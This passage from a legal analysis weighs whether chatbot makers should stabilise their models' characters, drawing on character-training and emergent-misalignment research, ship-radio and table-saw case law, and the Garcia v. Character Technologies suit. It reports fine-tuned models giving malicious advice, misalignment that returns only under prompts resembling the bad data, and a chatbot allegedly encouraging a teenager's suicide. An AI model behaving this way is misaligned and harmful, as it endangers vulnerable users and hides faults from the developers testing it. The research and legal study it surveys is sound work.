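Persona vectors deal with one trait at a time, mostly traits a developer wants to avoid, while character training trains the model towards a written description of the whole character the developer wants. The large laboratories already do this. *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) explains that Anthropic builds on Constitutional AI, a method in which a model criticises its own answers against written principles. OpenAI trains its models to follow its Model Spec, which lists the behaviour it wants. Neither company discloses the full procedure, and the RLHF Book's *An Introduction to Character Training* describes the technique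 as largely unexplored in public research as of mid-2026.

Maiya and colleagues therefore built an open version. They wrote constitutions for 11 characters, each with about ten first-person statements. The constitution for the humorous character includes "I am not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter". A larger model read the constitution and answered a set of prompts in character, while the model in training answered the same prompts without it. Training then made the model more likely to give the larger model's answers and less likely to give its own. Next, the partly trained model wrote 10,000 reflections on its own character and 2,000 conversations with itself, and the researchers trained it on those as well. They did this for three models, all with fewer than 10 billion parameters.

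To test whether the characters held, the researchers added instructions to 500 prompts, in eight wordings, telling the model to drop any role-play and answer naturally. A classifier then predicted from each answer which character the model was playing. On average, character training held up best. When a character came only from a system prompt, the standing instructions a deployer writes, the model often reverted to a generic assistant. Steering held up well in two of the three models.

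In a second test, the original model gave the first answer and the character-trained model then continued after the prompt "Tell me more". The classifier scored between 0.86 and 0.95, where 1 is perfect. For models trained without the self-written material, it scored between 0.66 and 0.84.

So a written character can withstand some pressure. The system prompt, often the only tool a deployer has, is the weakest way to instill a character. Neither test resembles the conversations in the lawsuits, because each lasted at most two turns and none of the pressure came from a user who was lonely, delusional or suicidal.

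Character training also stabilises whatever character the constitution describes. The 11 characters included a sycophantic flatterer and a saboteur that gives harmful advice. Among the benign ones, a "flourishing" character that tells hard truths moved further from sycophancy than a "loving" one that validates feelings. In a design-defect case, a plaintiff could therefore argue that the written character itself is defective, without showing that the model departed from it.

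Maiya and colleagues report little or no effect on general ability, which is mostly right. But Qwen 2.5 7B's score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, fell from 54.7% to 47.9% with the flourishing character and to 47.4% with the loving one, while its score on a common-sense test rose by about ten points. The computing fits an academic budget because the researchers trained a small set of add-on weights instead of the whole model. They also published their code, so a fine-tuner with an open model can repeat the procedure.

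Fine-tuning can also make a model's character less consistent by accident. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) measured how consistently models repeat an answer when they play the same character and get the same question. Fine-tuning on insecure code cut this consistency by 75% on average across four model families, and fine-tuning on good code cut it by 60%. The answers usually changed little after fine-tuning on good code. In GPT-4o, repeated ratings then differed by four points or more in only 2 of 3,000 cases, compared with 109 after insecure code. Still, a chatbot's character may depend on work by two companies, and each could blame the other if the chatbot breaks character.

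A plaintiff would have unusually good evidence, because the developer has written down how the product was supposed to behave. If the developer promised in a constitution that the assistant would point isolated users towards other people, and transcripts show it doing the opposite, the plaintiff can compare the two. The preference data and any tests of the assistant's character would show how seriously the developer took the promise.

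### Emergent misalignment and its repair

Fine-tuning a model for another purpose can also change its character. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning GPT-4o to write insecure code made it give malicious answers about unrelated subjects, an effect they called emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found the same effect when they trained models on bad advice (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). One model trained to give wrong answers about car maintenance suggested robbing a bank when asked for ways to make money quickly.

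Wang and colleagues looked for the cause with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations into features, many of which a person can interpret. They compared its 2.1 million features before and after the bad training, selected the 1,000 most promising of those that had become more active, and steered the model with each one. The strongest is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, such as war criminals and fictional villains, so they named it the "toxic persona" feature. Turning it up made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and turning it down suppressed misalignment in the models that had undergone the bad training.

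Their explanation is that pre-training teaches a model many characters, including bad ones. Bad advice is more likely to come from a bad character, so training on it strengthens that character and makes the model more likely to show the character's other behaviour too.

To repair the model trained on insecure code, the researchers fine-tuned it on secure code. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a shorter account of the same study, reports 0% misalignment after 30 steps, or 120 examples. The full paper reports 0.1% after 35 steps, because of one ambiguous answer. Fine-tuning on correct health advice worked nearly as well, leaving 0.5%. When the researchers tested for a wider range of misbehaviour, some kinds had not returned to their original level after 180 steps.

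A defendant could hardly argue that 120 examples are too great a burden, but it is harder to know whether the repair has worked. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) took a GPT-4o model damaged by bad training data and trained it on up to 10,000 good examples, after which it passed the standard tests. When they told it to format its answers as computer code, which resembled the bad data, misaligned answers were ten times as common, though still only 0.41%.

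Mixing good and bad data from the start hid the problem better. When 20% of the data was insecure code, GPT-4o's rate was below 0.4% on ordinary prompts and 22.3% with the coding instruction. In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on recipes in which only the fish dishes were poisonous. It gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to someone bored on a fishing trip, and never to someone bored on a road trip.

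Passing a test after a repair is therefore weaker evidence of care than it looks. A careful developer would also test with prompts that resemble the bad data, which requires knowing what that data was. If the problem came from training on flattering replies to emotional messages, for example, emotional messages might bring it back. Nobody has tested that case, but it would fit the pattern Dubiński and colleagues found.

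Their experiments used OpenAI's commercial service to train GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, without access to the models' internals, so both developers and fine-tuners can attempt corrective fine-tuning. A company that only deploys the model would have to ask its supplier to do it. The repair leaves the corrective examples, the test scores from before and after, and usually a saved copy of the model from each stage, all of which an expert could examine later.

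*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) confirmed the main finding in four open models. Bad training strengthened features for deception, manipulation and jailbreak characters and weakened features tied to the assistant's identity. Steering a single feature returned misaligned models nearly to their original rates of misalignment. The researchers also traced the harmful features to human-written web text about villains and domination. Training on that text did not reliably cause misalignment, but training on artificial question-and-answer pairs derived from it did. Developers write or generate such pairs themselves, so they are well placed to check them.

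Monitoring a model's internal features may reveal misalignment before its behaviour does. Wang and colleagues saw the toxic persona feature rise when only 5% of the training data was bad, while their ordinary tests showed no misalignment. Those tests detected it at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code. A developer that monitored the feature would know of a risk sooner, and a plaintiff could use that knowledge to show that the harm was foreseeable. A cautious legal department might therefore oppose monitoring.

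In a side finding relevant to the injury cases, the paper reports that a version of GPT-4o without safety training, which OpenAI used for internal evaluations, recommended suicide to users unprompted. Fine-tuning on harmless human-written data made this worse. OpenAI's researchers therefore knew by June 2025 that a model closely related to the public ChatGPT could behave this way and that harmless training data could strengthen the behaviour, although the finding does not show that the public ChatGPT did so.

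### Comparison with activation capping

Capping and the training methods place different demands on whoever uses them. On computing and lost ability, none looks prohibitive.

| Method | Who can apply it | Cost | Record it leaves | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona vectors, for screening data and preventative steering | Developer, or fine-tuner with access to activations | Under 1 to about 10 processor-hours per trait; some loss of new knowledge | Data scores, vector, layer and strength | Blocked reinforcement learning in one test; can change refusals |
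| Character training | Developer, or fine-tuner with training access | Thousands of generated examples; mixed effects on ability | Written character, training data, character tests | Stabilises a bad character as readily as a good one |
| Corrective fine-tuning | Developer or fine-tuner, including through a paid service | As few as 120 examples | Corrective data, scores before and after, saved models | Problems can return when prompts resemble the bad data |
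| Activation capping | Whoever runs the model and controls its activations | A small calculation per word fragment; little measured loss of ability | Limit, layers and, if the operator logs them, each intervention | No published use in a commercial chatbot; settings do not carry over between languages |

A developer could combine training with a cap, since training sets the character a conversation starts from and a cap limits how far the model can move from it. Lu and colleagues replayed conversations with distressed users under a cap, but none of the training studies did anything similar. The closest is Wang and colleagues' set of 44 test prompts, which includes only four from vulnerable users, each a single message. A large developer could fill this gap by training two versions of a model and replaying the same long conversations through both. Without that experiment, a plaintiff's expert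 can show that training changes a model's character but has little basis for saying that it would have changed the conversation that preceded a death.

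## How courts treated earlier safety devices: ship radios and table saws

Plaintiffs suing over other products have also had to argue that a defendant should have used an existing safety device that seemed to work but that most of the industry had not adopted. American courts considered radio receivers on coastal tugs in 1932 and, from about 2010, flesh-detecting brakes on table saws. The tug owner lost, while the saw makers lost some cases and won others, often on similar evidence.

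### Tugs without working radios

In March 1928, the tugs *Montrose* and *Hooper* were each towing three coal barges from Norfolk, Virginia, to New York. At about midnight on 8 March, in fair weather, they passed the Delaware Breakwater, where they could have sheltered. A gale caught them off New Jersey, and the last barge in each tow sank with its cargo.

Judge Learned Hand explained in *The T. J. Hooper* (1932) that the weather bureau at Arlington broadcast two forecasts a day. That evening's forecast was for winds "becoming fresh to strong", but the tugs did not receive it. Each tug had a radio receiver, but it belonged to the master and did not work. The tugs' owner had neither supplied nor supervised the sets. The trial judge ruled that the tugs were unseaworthy (unfit for the voyage) without working receivers.

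Hand upheld the judgment against the owner, even though only one competing line equipped its tugs with radios. He reasoned that common practice usually matches reasonable care, but that a whole trade "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices". Some precautions, he wrote, are so important that "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission".

Hand's decision was narrower than those lines, which make custom look almost irrelevant. He found no settled custom either way, because some tugs had receivers and others did not, so he did not have to rule on a device that nobody used. When practice is divided like this, a court can conclude that those who used the device were right and the others too slack.

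The facts also made the case fairly easy. A tug towing half a mile of loaded barges had little power to manoeuvre and no way to get the forecast except by radio. Hand described a suitable set as cheap and reasonably reliable if kept in repair, but he was writing four years after the storm, and the date at which a court should judge a technology is itself disputed.

The court also had stronger evidence than most plaintiffs can offer of what a radio would have changed. Four other tows had put into the Breakwater that afternoon, partly because of a morning forecast that was milder than the evening one. The master of the *Montrose* testified that he would have done the same if he had heard the evening forecast.

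### Osorio and the flesh-detecting brake

In 1999, Stephen Gass, a patent lawyer with a doctorate in physics, invented SawStop, a brake for table saws. According to a 2014 article for defence lawyers in The Verdict, the saw puts a small electric current on the blade and monitors it. A hand touching the blade changes the current, and an aluminium brake then stops the blade in about five milliseconds, fast enough to turn an amputation into a nick. Each stop destroys the brake and the blade. Gass offered the technology to several major manufacturers, including Ryobi in 2000, and none of them adopted it.

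Carlos Osorio worked for a company that installed hardwood floors. In April 2005, his left hand slipped into the blade of a Ryobi saw that his employer had bought for $179. He sued, with Gass as his main expert witness, and the jury awarded him $1.5 million. It also found him 35% at fault, but he kept the full award because the jury had found a breach of the implied warranty of merchantability. In Massachusetts, that claim works much like strict product liability.

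In *Osorio v. One World Technologies*, Ryobi raised objections on appeal that an AI developer would recognise. Judge Torruella (2011) considered each objection and upheld the verdict.

Ryobi's main objection was that a saw with the brake would be larger, heavier and more expensive, and it argued that Osorio had to prove his alternative acceptable on all these points. Gass had testified that the brake would add less than $150 to the price. According to JLC's *Table-Saw Lawsuit Rattles Power-Tool Industry*, that figure included $70 for one brake cartridge, and a defence expert said a competing design might add only $55. Gass conceded that wet or pressure-treated wood could set off the brake by mistake, and the two sides disagreed over whether a small saw could absorb the force of a sudden stop. Torruella held that Massachusetts law left all of this to the jury, which had to weigh the cost and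 drawbacks of the new design against the danger of the old one.

Industry practice did not protect Ryobi either, because Torruella held that a plaintiff can win even if nobody was using the alternative design at the time. He also did not accept someone else's ownership of the technology as an excuse. Ryobi had had the chance to negotiate a licence with Gass, though it has maintained in other litigation that his terms were unreasonable.

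Ryobi made a better argument about consumer choice. The company said that Osorio was attacking the whole category of cheap portable saws, and that buyers should be free to choose one. It cited a case in which a court refused to hold a Volkswagen minibus defective merely because it protected its occupants less well than an ordinary car. Torruella replied that this defence applies when a plaintiff offers no safer alternative, but the jury had heard hours of testimony about one.

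The appeal court asked only whether a reasonable jury could have sided with Osorio on this evidence. It did not rule that table saws must have brakes, so another jury could hear much the same evidence and side with Ryobi.

### Table-saw cases that went the other way

In 2012, an Illinois jury found for the table-saw maker Ryobi against Brandon Stollings, who had lost an index finger and parts of other fingers. Hamilton (2013), writing for the federal appeals court, ordered a new trial because Ryobi's lawyers had told the jury that the suit was a scheme to force manufacturers to license the safety brake. In 2014, a Minnesota jury rejected a $6.4 million claim against Ryobi and related companies. Johnson & Bell (2014), the law firm that defended them, reported more than 200 similar suits against table-saw manufacturers.

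Other plaintiffs' claims about the brake never reached a jury. In *Dixon v. Home Depot* (2015), a federal judge in Louisiana dismissed the brake claim for lack of competent evidence about the brake's cost and how much it would reduce the saw's usefulness. Gass refused to testify, and the remaining expert had not tested whether the brake would fit that saw or a similar one. The judge added that even Gass's testimony from *Osorio* and *Stollings* would have been insufficient, because it did not address the extra weight, the loss of portability or the effect on sales.

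Dixon's other claim involved simpler devices but had better evidence, and it survived. The devices were a better blade guard and a riving knife, a piece of metal behind the blade that helps stop the wood from being thrown back at the user. The knife cost less than a dollar to make and the guard about $10, and the defendants did not dispute that the safety benefit outweighed the burden.

In *Fortune v. Techtronic Industries* (2015), a federal judge in Utah did not decide whether the brake was feasible. Under Utah law, the saw was presumed not defective because it met the applicable standards. To overcome that presumption, the plaintiff had to show that the saw was more dangerous than an ordinary buyer would expect, but ordinary buyers already know that a spinning blade can cut them.

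A Florida judge treated compliance differently in *Anderson v. Techtronic Industries* (2015). Ryobi's saw met a voluntary industry standard, but the judge kept that standard from the jury because it covered blade guards, not flesh detection. Hand had likewise treated a statute on ships' radio transmitters as irrelevant because his case was about receivers.

The *Anderson* jury found the saw's design defective but did not find the manufacturer negligent. A plaintiff can evidently win a case over a missing safety device without showing that the maker fell below the standard of care. The jury put 75% of the fault on the plaintiff, who was left with $26,949.37. In documents included in the evidence, Ryobi estimated that the brake would have added less than $100 to the manufacturing cost and raised the retail price to $230, whereas defence experts had predicted a tenfold price increase.

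*Chavez v. Delta International Machinery* concerned a different device, an interlock that would stop a saw from running unless its guard was in place. The plaintiff's expert said that the saw could still make "almost all types of cuts". The New York Appellate Division (2015) rejected the claim as a matter of law because "almost all" meant that some cuts would have become impossible. This seems harsh, since most safety devices limit the user in some way, but it shows that even a small loss of function can defeat a claim in some courts.

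### The federal rule that the regulator withdrew

The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) could have settled the matter for new saws. It opened a rulemaking in October 2011, six days after the *Osorio* appeal decision. According to a notice in the Federal Register (2025), the CPSC's 2017 proposal set a performance test without naming a device. When a probe standing in for a finger approached the spinning blade at one metre per second, the saw had to limit the depth of the cut to 3.5 millimetres.

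*Statement of Commissioner Robert S. Adler* supported a rule, citing staff estimates that the technology would prevent or lessen 70% to 90% of blade-contact injuries and that a rule would yield net benefits of $625 million to $2.3 billion a year.

The costs were also high. The SBA Office of Advocacy's *CPSC Seeks Comments on Its Proposed Safety Standard* (2023) gives the commission's estimate that redesigning and retooling each model would cost $100,000 to $700,000. A letter to SawStop published by the CPSC (2023) refers to a staff view that the rule could add more than $1,000 to the price of a saw, far more than the plaintiffs' side told the *Osorio* and *Anderson* juries.

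Patents were the other obstacle. A manufacturer could in principle pass the test with its own design. Bosch had tried to sell one, but the US International Trade Commission reports that one of its judges found in 2016 that it infringed two SawStop patents. Feldman (2023) objected in *Proposed Standard for Table Saws Would Create Harmful Monopoly* that the company that had petitioned for the rule held more than 100 related patents.

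SawStop offered to give up one patent once a proposed safety rule took effect, according to *SawStop to Dedicate Patent to Public Amid Proposed Safety Rule* (Occupational Health & Safety, 2024). Three months later, Feldman and Dziak noted in *Table Saw Lawsuit Underscores SawStop's Intention to Act as a "Gatekeeper"* (2024) that the company had just sued another competitor for infringement.

The commission announced in August 2025 that it was abandoning the rule and formally withdrew the proposal in September, almost 14 years after the rulemaking began. The CPSC's *Statement on the Withdrawal of Costly, Unsupported, and Anti-Competitive Rulemakings* (2025) attributes the decision to concerns about cost, consumer choice and competition. It gives these reasons for six rulemakings together and does not find that the brake fails to work.

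### How persona stabilization compares

Radio receivers were an established product by 1932. The brake was newer when the saw cases arose. Gass had only recently begun selling saws when Osorio was hurt, and according to *Dixon*, nobody had yet built the brake into a saw like the plaintiff's by 2009. Activation capping is at an earlier stage than either. It is about where the brake was in 2000, when its inventor had a working device but no saw on sale contained it. Character training is much further along, because Anthropic and OpenAI already use it. A developer that made no effort to train its model's character would therefore be in the tug owner's position. A developer that left out activation capping could respond that no developer is publicly known to use it. The plaintiff would then need Hand's broader statement about universal disregard, which Hand did not have to apply to radios.

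The published costs of capping and corrective fine-tuning are low, which should help plaintiffs, but *Dixon* is a warning against relying on such figures. An expert would have to estimate the cost of building, testing and maintaining the method in the defendant's own product. In another saw case, reported by Lexis Legal News (2015), a Florida judge barred an expert from estimating how long it would take to put the brake into a consumer-ready benchtop saw, because the expert had no reliable basis for doing so. The best source may be the developer's internal tests, as Ryobi's documents were in *Anderson*.

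The case for persona methods is weakest on independent testing. In *Stollings*, the economist John Graham estimated that the lack of a brake costs society $753 per saw over its lifetime. He multiplied the average cost of an injury by the chance of one and by the brake's effectiveness, which he put at 90%. By this estimate, a brake is clearly worth adding at $150 but not at $1,000. The trial judge excluded Graham's testimony because he doubted the 90% figure, but the appeal court held that this was a mistake. Nobody could do this calculation for a persona method today, because nobody has measured how often drift injures users or what share of those injuries the method would prevent. Persona methods also have no accepted test comparable to the 3.5-millimetre limit.

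The source of the evidence could also be a problem. Gass stood to profit from his testimony, and Hamilton considered it fair for Ryobi to attack his credibility for that reason. Several of the Assistant Axis researchers are employed by Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, and OpenAI's lawyers would presumably mention that.

AI developers could adopt persona methods more easily than saw makers could adopt the brake. Lu and colleagues published the capping rule and their settings, and Maiya and colleagues released the code for character training. Publication does not rule out patents, but a developer would have trouble claiming that a competitor had withheld the method. A company that rents another developer's model has a better excuse for not using these methods.

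The effect on usefulness depends on the product. A false trigger on a saw destroys a blade and a $70 cartridge, whereas an unnecessary cap may only make a reply a little flatter. But unnecessary capping would happen far more often, because the published limit is close to the average for ordinary replies. For a general assistant, this looks like a modest loss. A company that sells role-play could use the argument from *Chavez* that the safer design prevents some legitimate uses altogether, and nobody has tested capping on fiction well enough to answer it.

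### The strongest arguments for and against the comparison

In one respect, chatbot plaintiffs have a better case than the saw plaintiffs. The Utah claim failed because the danger of a saw blade is obvious. A lonely user has much less reason to expect a product sold as a helpful assistant to encourage their isolation after weeks of conversation, and a user who is becoming delusional may be unable to notice the danger. Hand gave weight to the fact that the tugs had no other way to learn of the danger. Chatbot users are in a similar position because they see only their own conversations, while the developer can test its model over thousands of long ones.

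Anyone can check whether a radio has received a forecast or a brake has stopped a blade. A persona method, however, changes the probabilities of different replies. Its settings may not carry over to another model or language, and its benefit depends on how a person responds to the changed words. The brake limits the injury directly, so Gass did not have to predict what Osorio would have done next. The tug owner's opponents did have to make such a prediction, but they had the *Montrose*'s own master and four other tows to support it.

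This second argument seems stronger for now, at least for capping. But it depends on evidence being missing, and developers are best able to supply that evidence. If one developer ran a large trial on realistic conversations and published a clear benefit, the others would find it much harder to explain why they had done nothing.

### Whether the common law adapts well to AI

Hand dealt with radio without a new statute, and some scholars think AI needs none either. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that the general rules of tort, contract and criminal law can handle AI as well as they handled earlier inventions. He argues that legislators who write rules for one technology must guess how it will develop, and that such rules tend to lock in early designs and protect established companies.

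The table-saw rule illustrates this worry because it could have given one patent holder power over a whole market. A 2026 statute that required activation capping by name might likewise keep that method mandatory even if researchers soon improved on it.

The same history also shows weaknesses in the courts' approach. According to The Verdict, ten years after the brake went on sale, no other manufacturer had licensed it or offered a competing version, despite all the lawsuits. A company could not have learned from the decisions whether it needed a brake, because the answer varied with the state, the experts and the jury. Legislatures caused some of that variation, as Utah did with its presumption, but much of it comes from letting juries weigh the same factors case by case. An AI developer with users in every state would face the same uncertainty.

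Negligence law seldom compensates purely emotional harm, so Dickinson's further claim that "harm is still harm" is too hasty. Judges also need cases to decide, and some of the first about chatbots, *Garcia* and its related suits, have settled.

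## Garcia v. Character Technologies: when playing a character is the product

In May 2025, in the only substantial ruling before *Garcia v. Character Technologies* settled, Judge Anne Conway of the federal court in Orlando, Florida, decided which of a mother's claims over her son's death could go forward. The company's app, Character.AI, offers conversations with fictional characters, and the chatbot allegedly stayed in character to the end. This makes the case a hard test for any rule that developers must keep a chatbot in character.

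### The facts alleged

On a motion to dismiss, a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks whether they would support a legal claim. The facts in *Order* (2025), from the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, are therefore Megan Garcia's allegations, which no court has tested.

Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas developed a conversational model called LaMDA at Google. In 2021 they wanted to release it, but Google refused, citing its safety and fairness policies. Google employees had warned that users might read too much meaning into a model's text. The two men left that November to found Character Technologies, which launched Character.AI about a year later. Users can talk to the app's default characters or create their own by entering a name, a description and a definition. The characters stutter and say "Uhm", and many insist they are real people.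 Until August 2024, the app was rated for children aged 12 and over.

Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer III, downloaded the app in April 2023, when he was 14. He talked to characters presented as a teacher and a licensed therapist, but mostly to characters from *Game of Thrones*, and some of those conversations were sexual. Within a couple of months he was addicted. He spent more time alone in his room, quit the basketball team and wrote in a journal that he could not go a day without the character Daenerys Targaryen. A therapist who did not know about the app diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder.

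In February 2024, his parents confiscated his phone. Five days later he found it and promised Daenerys that he would come home to her. The character asked him to come as soon as possible. When he suggested coming right then, it encouraged him. He took his own life moments later.

### The claims that survived

Garcia's claims included strict product liability, negligence, wrongful death, deceptive trade practices and intentional infliction of emotional distress. Conway dismissed only the emotional distress claim. She held that such a claim typically requires offensive physical contact, and that in any case the chatbot's conduct was aimed at Sewell, not at his mother, who was not present.

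Her ruling on negligence bears most directly on the standard of care. Garcia had argued that the company had a special relationship with Sewell, but Conway noted that Garcia cited no authority for basing one on control of an app. A hospital has such a relationship with a patient because it confines and supervises them. Conway relied instead on a broader Florida rule that anyone who creates a general and foreseeable risk of harm must take precautions if they can control that risk. Garcia's allegation that the defendants knew the app's dangers and released it anyway was enough to establish a duty at this stage.

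Conway did not decide what precautions the duty required. Her ruling does not address activation capping, character training or any other way of stabilising a persona, so a lawyer cannot cite *Garcia* as authority for or against these techniques. The law professor Eric Goldman cautioned in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early wins like this one might give plaintiffs false hope.

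The case never reached trial. In January 2026, Garcia agreed to settle with Character Technologies, its founders and Google. Fortune (2026) reported that the agreement was "in principle", that the companies had disclosed no details and that the filings contained no admission of liability. According to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026), the court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the case for good cause. Kentucky sued Character Technologies the day after the agreement. Bloomberg Government describes that suit as the first chatbot harm case by a state.

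### Design defects and the ideas inside the app

Strict product liability applies only to products, and the defendants argued that Character.AI was a service. Courts generally do not treat words, images and ideas as products. Conway cited decisions rejecting such claims over *Dungeons & Dragons* and over violent video games and films. *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?* (Tone, 2026) describes two foragers who relied on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*, ate a poisonous species and needed liver transplants. They sued the publisher, claiming the book was a defective product, and a federal appeals court ruled against them in 1991.

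Software can still be a product when the complaint concerns how it works. In a Florida case that Conway cited, a man hit by a Lyft driver claimed the company's app had distracted the driver. The trial court treated the app as a product because the claim arose from the app's design, not from any idea in it.

Conway applied the same distinction to Character.AI. Garcia objected to content, such as sexual messages and remarks about suicide, but also to the app's design. It did not confirm users' ages, let them report problems or let them exclude indecent content, and its characters were programmed with human mannerisms. Conway held that Character.AI was a product so far as the claims arose from defects like these, and not from ideas or expressions within the app. *The Listener’s First Amendment* reads the ruling as treating the app as a product for the purposes of the motion without holding that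 it is one. Conway's wording seems a little firmer than that, but her ruling does not bind other courts.

A missing persona method is hard to place on either side of this line. The plaintiff could point out that a developer chooses how to train a character before any user arrives, and that Conway counted programming a character to say "Uhm" as a design choice, even though "Uhm" is text. The developer could reply that a persona method exists to change what a character says, so objecting to its absence means objecting to expression.

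The plaintiff's argument is stronger when it objects to the app's general design ("The app had no safeguard that continued to work during role-play") than when it objects to a line of dialogue ("Daenerys should not have said that"). Garcia's simpler proposals, such as age checks, avoid most of this difficulty. They resemble the riving knife in *Dixon*, where the claim about the knife survived but the claim about the more advanced saw brake did not. A negligence claim doesn't require a product, so it could continue even if a later court decided that chatbots are services.

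Congress could settle whether AI systems count as products. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* reports that Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would apply product liability law to AI systems.

### Which behaviour should stay constant?

"Keep the chatbot in character" could mean three things for an app like this, and they would have had very different effects on Sewell.

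A developer could hold the model to the Assistant persona, as published activation capping does. This might have helped in Garcia, as it did when Lu and colleagues replayed the conversation with a romantic companion. But the cap responds to how far the model is from the Assistant persona, not how dangerous its behavior is, so a cap strict enough to restrain a manipulative romantic character could also make the model worse at playing a harmless wizard.

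That would be a real loss of usefulness for adults, but a jury would probably give little weight to a 14-year-old losing a romantic role-play partner. A developer could limit the cap to minors' accounts only if it knew which accounts those were, which is the issue behind Garcia's complaint about age checks.

A developer could instead hold the model to the fictional role that the user chose. In Sewell's case, this could have preserved the harm. Daenerys professed love and asked him to stay faithful and come home, which fit the role of a devoted queen in a romance. A method that kept the chatbot in that role would have prevented the interruption he needed. Holding a chatbot to the role of a licensed therapist would likewise make its deception more consistent. Character training has the same weakness when the character itself is harmful.

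The third option is to keep certain safety behaviours constant in every role. A chatbot playing Daenerys could still be imperious and affectionate, but it would never write sexual messages to a child or claim to be human when sincerely asked, and it would drop the role if the user seemed to be in danger. Actors likewise stop a scene when a colleague is really hurt. If courts ever require persona stabilization in role-play products, only this version makes sense as a general rule.

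It is also the version with the least evidence. A developer might write the same commitments into every character's constitution, train on examples in which a character recognises danger and steps out of the story, or cap a harmful trait instead of capping distance from the Assistant. *Many Are My Names* found that a feature tied to the model's identity as a language model often stayed active while the model played other characters, which suggests that this is technically plausible. But none of the studies of capping or character training tested such a safeguard in a long role-play with a vulnerable user.

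A safeguard would have had difficulty recognising the danger in Sewell's last messages. "Come home" is an ordinary thing for a fictional lover to write, and a filter that looked only for words about suicide would probably have let it through. The system would have needed to connect the phrase with earlier parts of the relationship, including remarks about suicide. A plaintiff would have to show that the proposed safeguard could make that connection and that an interruption would have changed what happened next. Causation may be easier to prove for the earlier months, because a safeguard would have had many more chances to work and the sexual messages to a child needed no interpretation.

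### Who could have applied a technique?

Garcia also sued Google, which did not operate the app, on the theory that it had supplied a component. Under Florida law, a component's maker is liable if the component itself was defective and caused the harm. It can also be liable if it substantially participated in integrating the component into the finished product, and that integration made the product defective and caused the harm.

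Conway allowed the component claim against Google to proceed. She held that using technology similar to what Google had made public would not be enough to support it, but Garcia had also alleged that the underlying model was first built at Google, that Google contributed intellectual property, and that the app depended on chips and cloud services tailored to the company's needs. Conway also allowed a claim that Google had aided the company's wrongdoing, because internal research on LaMDA could support an inference that Google actually knew the product was defective. A Google spokesperson told Law360, for *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, that Google did not create, design or manage the app or any component of it.

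Even if every allegation were true, Google might still have been unable to stabilise the characters. A cloud provider's chips compute a model's activations, but the customer normally decides what the chips compute. Contributing early technology does not give a company control over a version that someone else later trains. Character Technologies trained and ran its own model, so it was best placed to use character training, a cap or both.

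Other chatbot businesses split this work among several companies. The model maker and any fine-tuner can change the model, but a deployer that can only use it through an online interface cannot. The deployer can still choose the supplier, write the character's instructions, check users' ages, insert reminders, run a separate monitor on conversations and end chats.

Florida's requirement that a defendant be in a position to control the risk suggests a sensible way to divide responsibility. A deployer should answer for the precautions it could take and for its own choices, such as selling romantic characters to children, while a maker should answer for what can be fixed only with access to the model. Conway did not divide responsibility this way, and each company could blame the other. The maker could say that the deployer told the model to play a lover, and the deployer could reply that the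 maker had provided no safeguard that kept working under that instruction. A maker that offered a cap or a role-play safeguard as a setting would weaken both excuses, because the deployer would have to explain why it left the setting off.

This question has become more pressing because the operator may be unable to pay. Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) quotes a filing that attributes the bankruptcy to high costs and "potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports debts of more than $50 million and an opening bid of $20 million. Future plaintiffs in a similar position would have good reason to pursue a wealthier supplier.

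A sale could also remove safeguards. The company had voluntarily restricted minors' access to some features, but 40 attorneys general warned that a buyer could reverse this, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). A voluntarily adopted persona method would be just as easy to remove. The Oregon Department of Justice's *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026) adds that the planned auction covered the chat histories of more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. Those chats may be the best record of how fictional characters behave with distressed users, but they would be hard to study without raising the same privacy objection that Oregon is making to the sale.

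### The First Amendment

The defendants' broadest argument was that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred all of Garcia's claims. Character Technologies' motion compared the case to earlier dismissed suits over music, films, television and video games, according to a presentation by George Mason University (2026). The company could argue that if a novelist is not liable when a reader imitates a character, the maker of an interactive character should not be either.

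Conway accepted part of this. A chatbot has no constitutional rights, but its users may have a right to receive its output, and she held that the company could assert that right for them. She then asked whether the output was speech. The defendants had compared it to video game dialogue without explaining what the two had in common. A game communicates its makers' ideas, but Conway doubted that anyone had chosen to express what a language model wrote.

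Conway drew this doubt from Justice Amy Coney Barrett's opinion in *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 Supreme Court case about social media. Barrett reasoned that an algorithm written to remove posts expressing a certain viewpoint carries out a human decision about expression, but she was less sure this was true when a company leaves the decision to a language model. Conway thought Character.AI's output looked more like the second situation, and wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" that it was speech "at this stage". She could have returned to the question with more evidence.

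The ruling drew quick criticism. The free-speech group FIRE supported an immediate appeal, and its *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* calls Conway's analysis "cursory". *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025), from the think tank American Enterprise Institute, argues that characters who answer users in words are engaging in speech. These critics have a point about the listener, since a reader can learn from or be moved by a text whoever or whatever produced it, and Conway had already accepted that users' rights were at stake.

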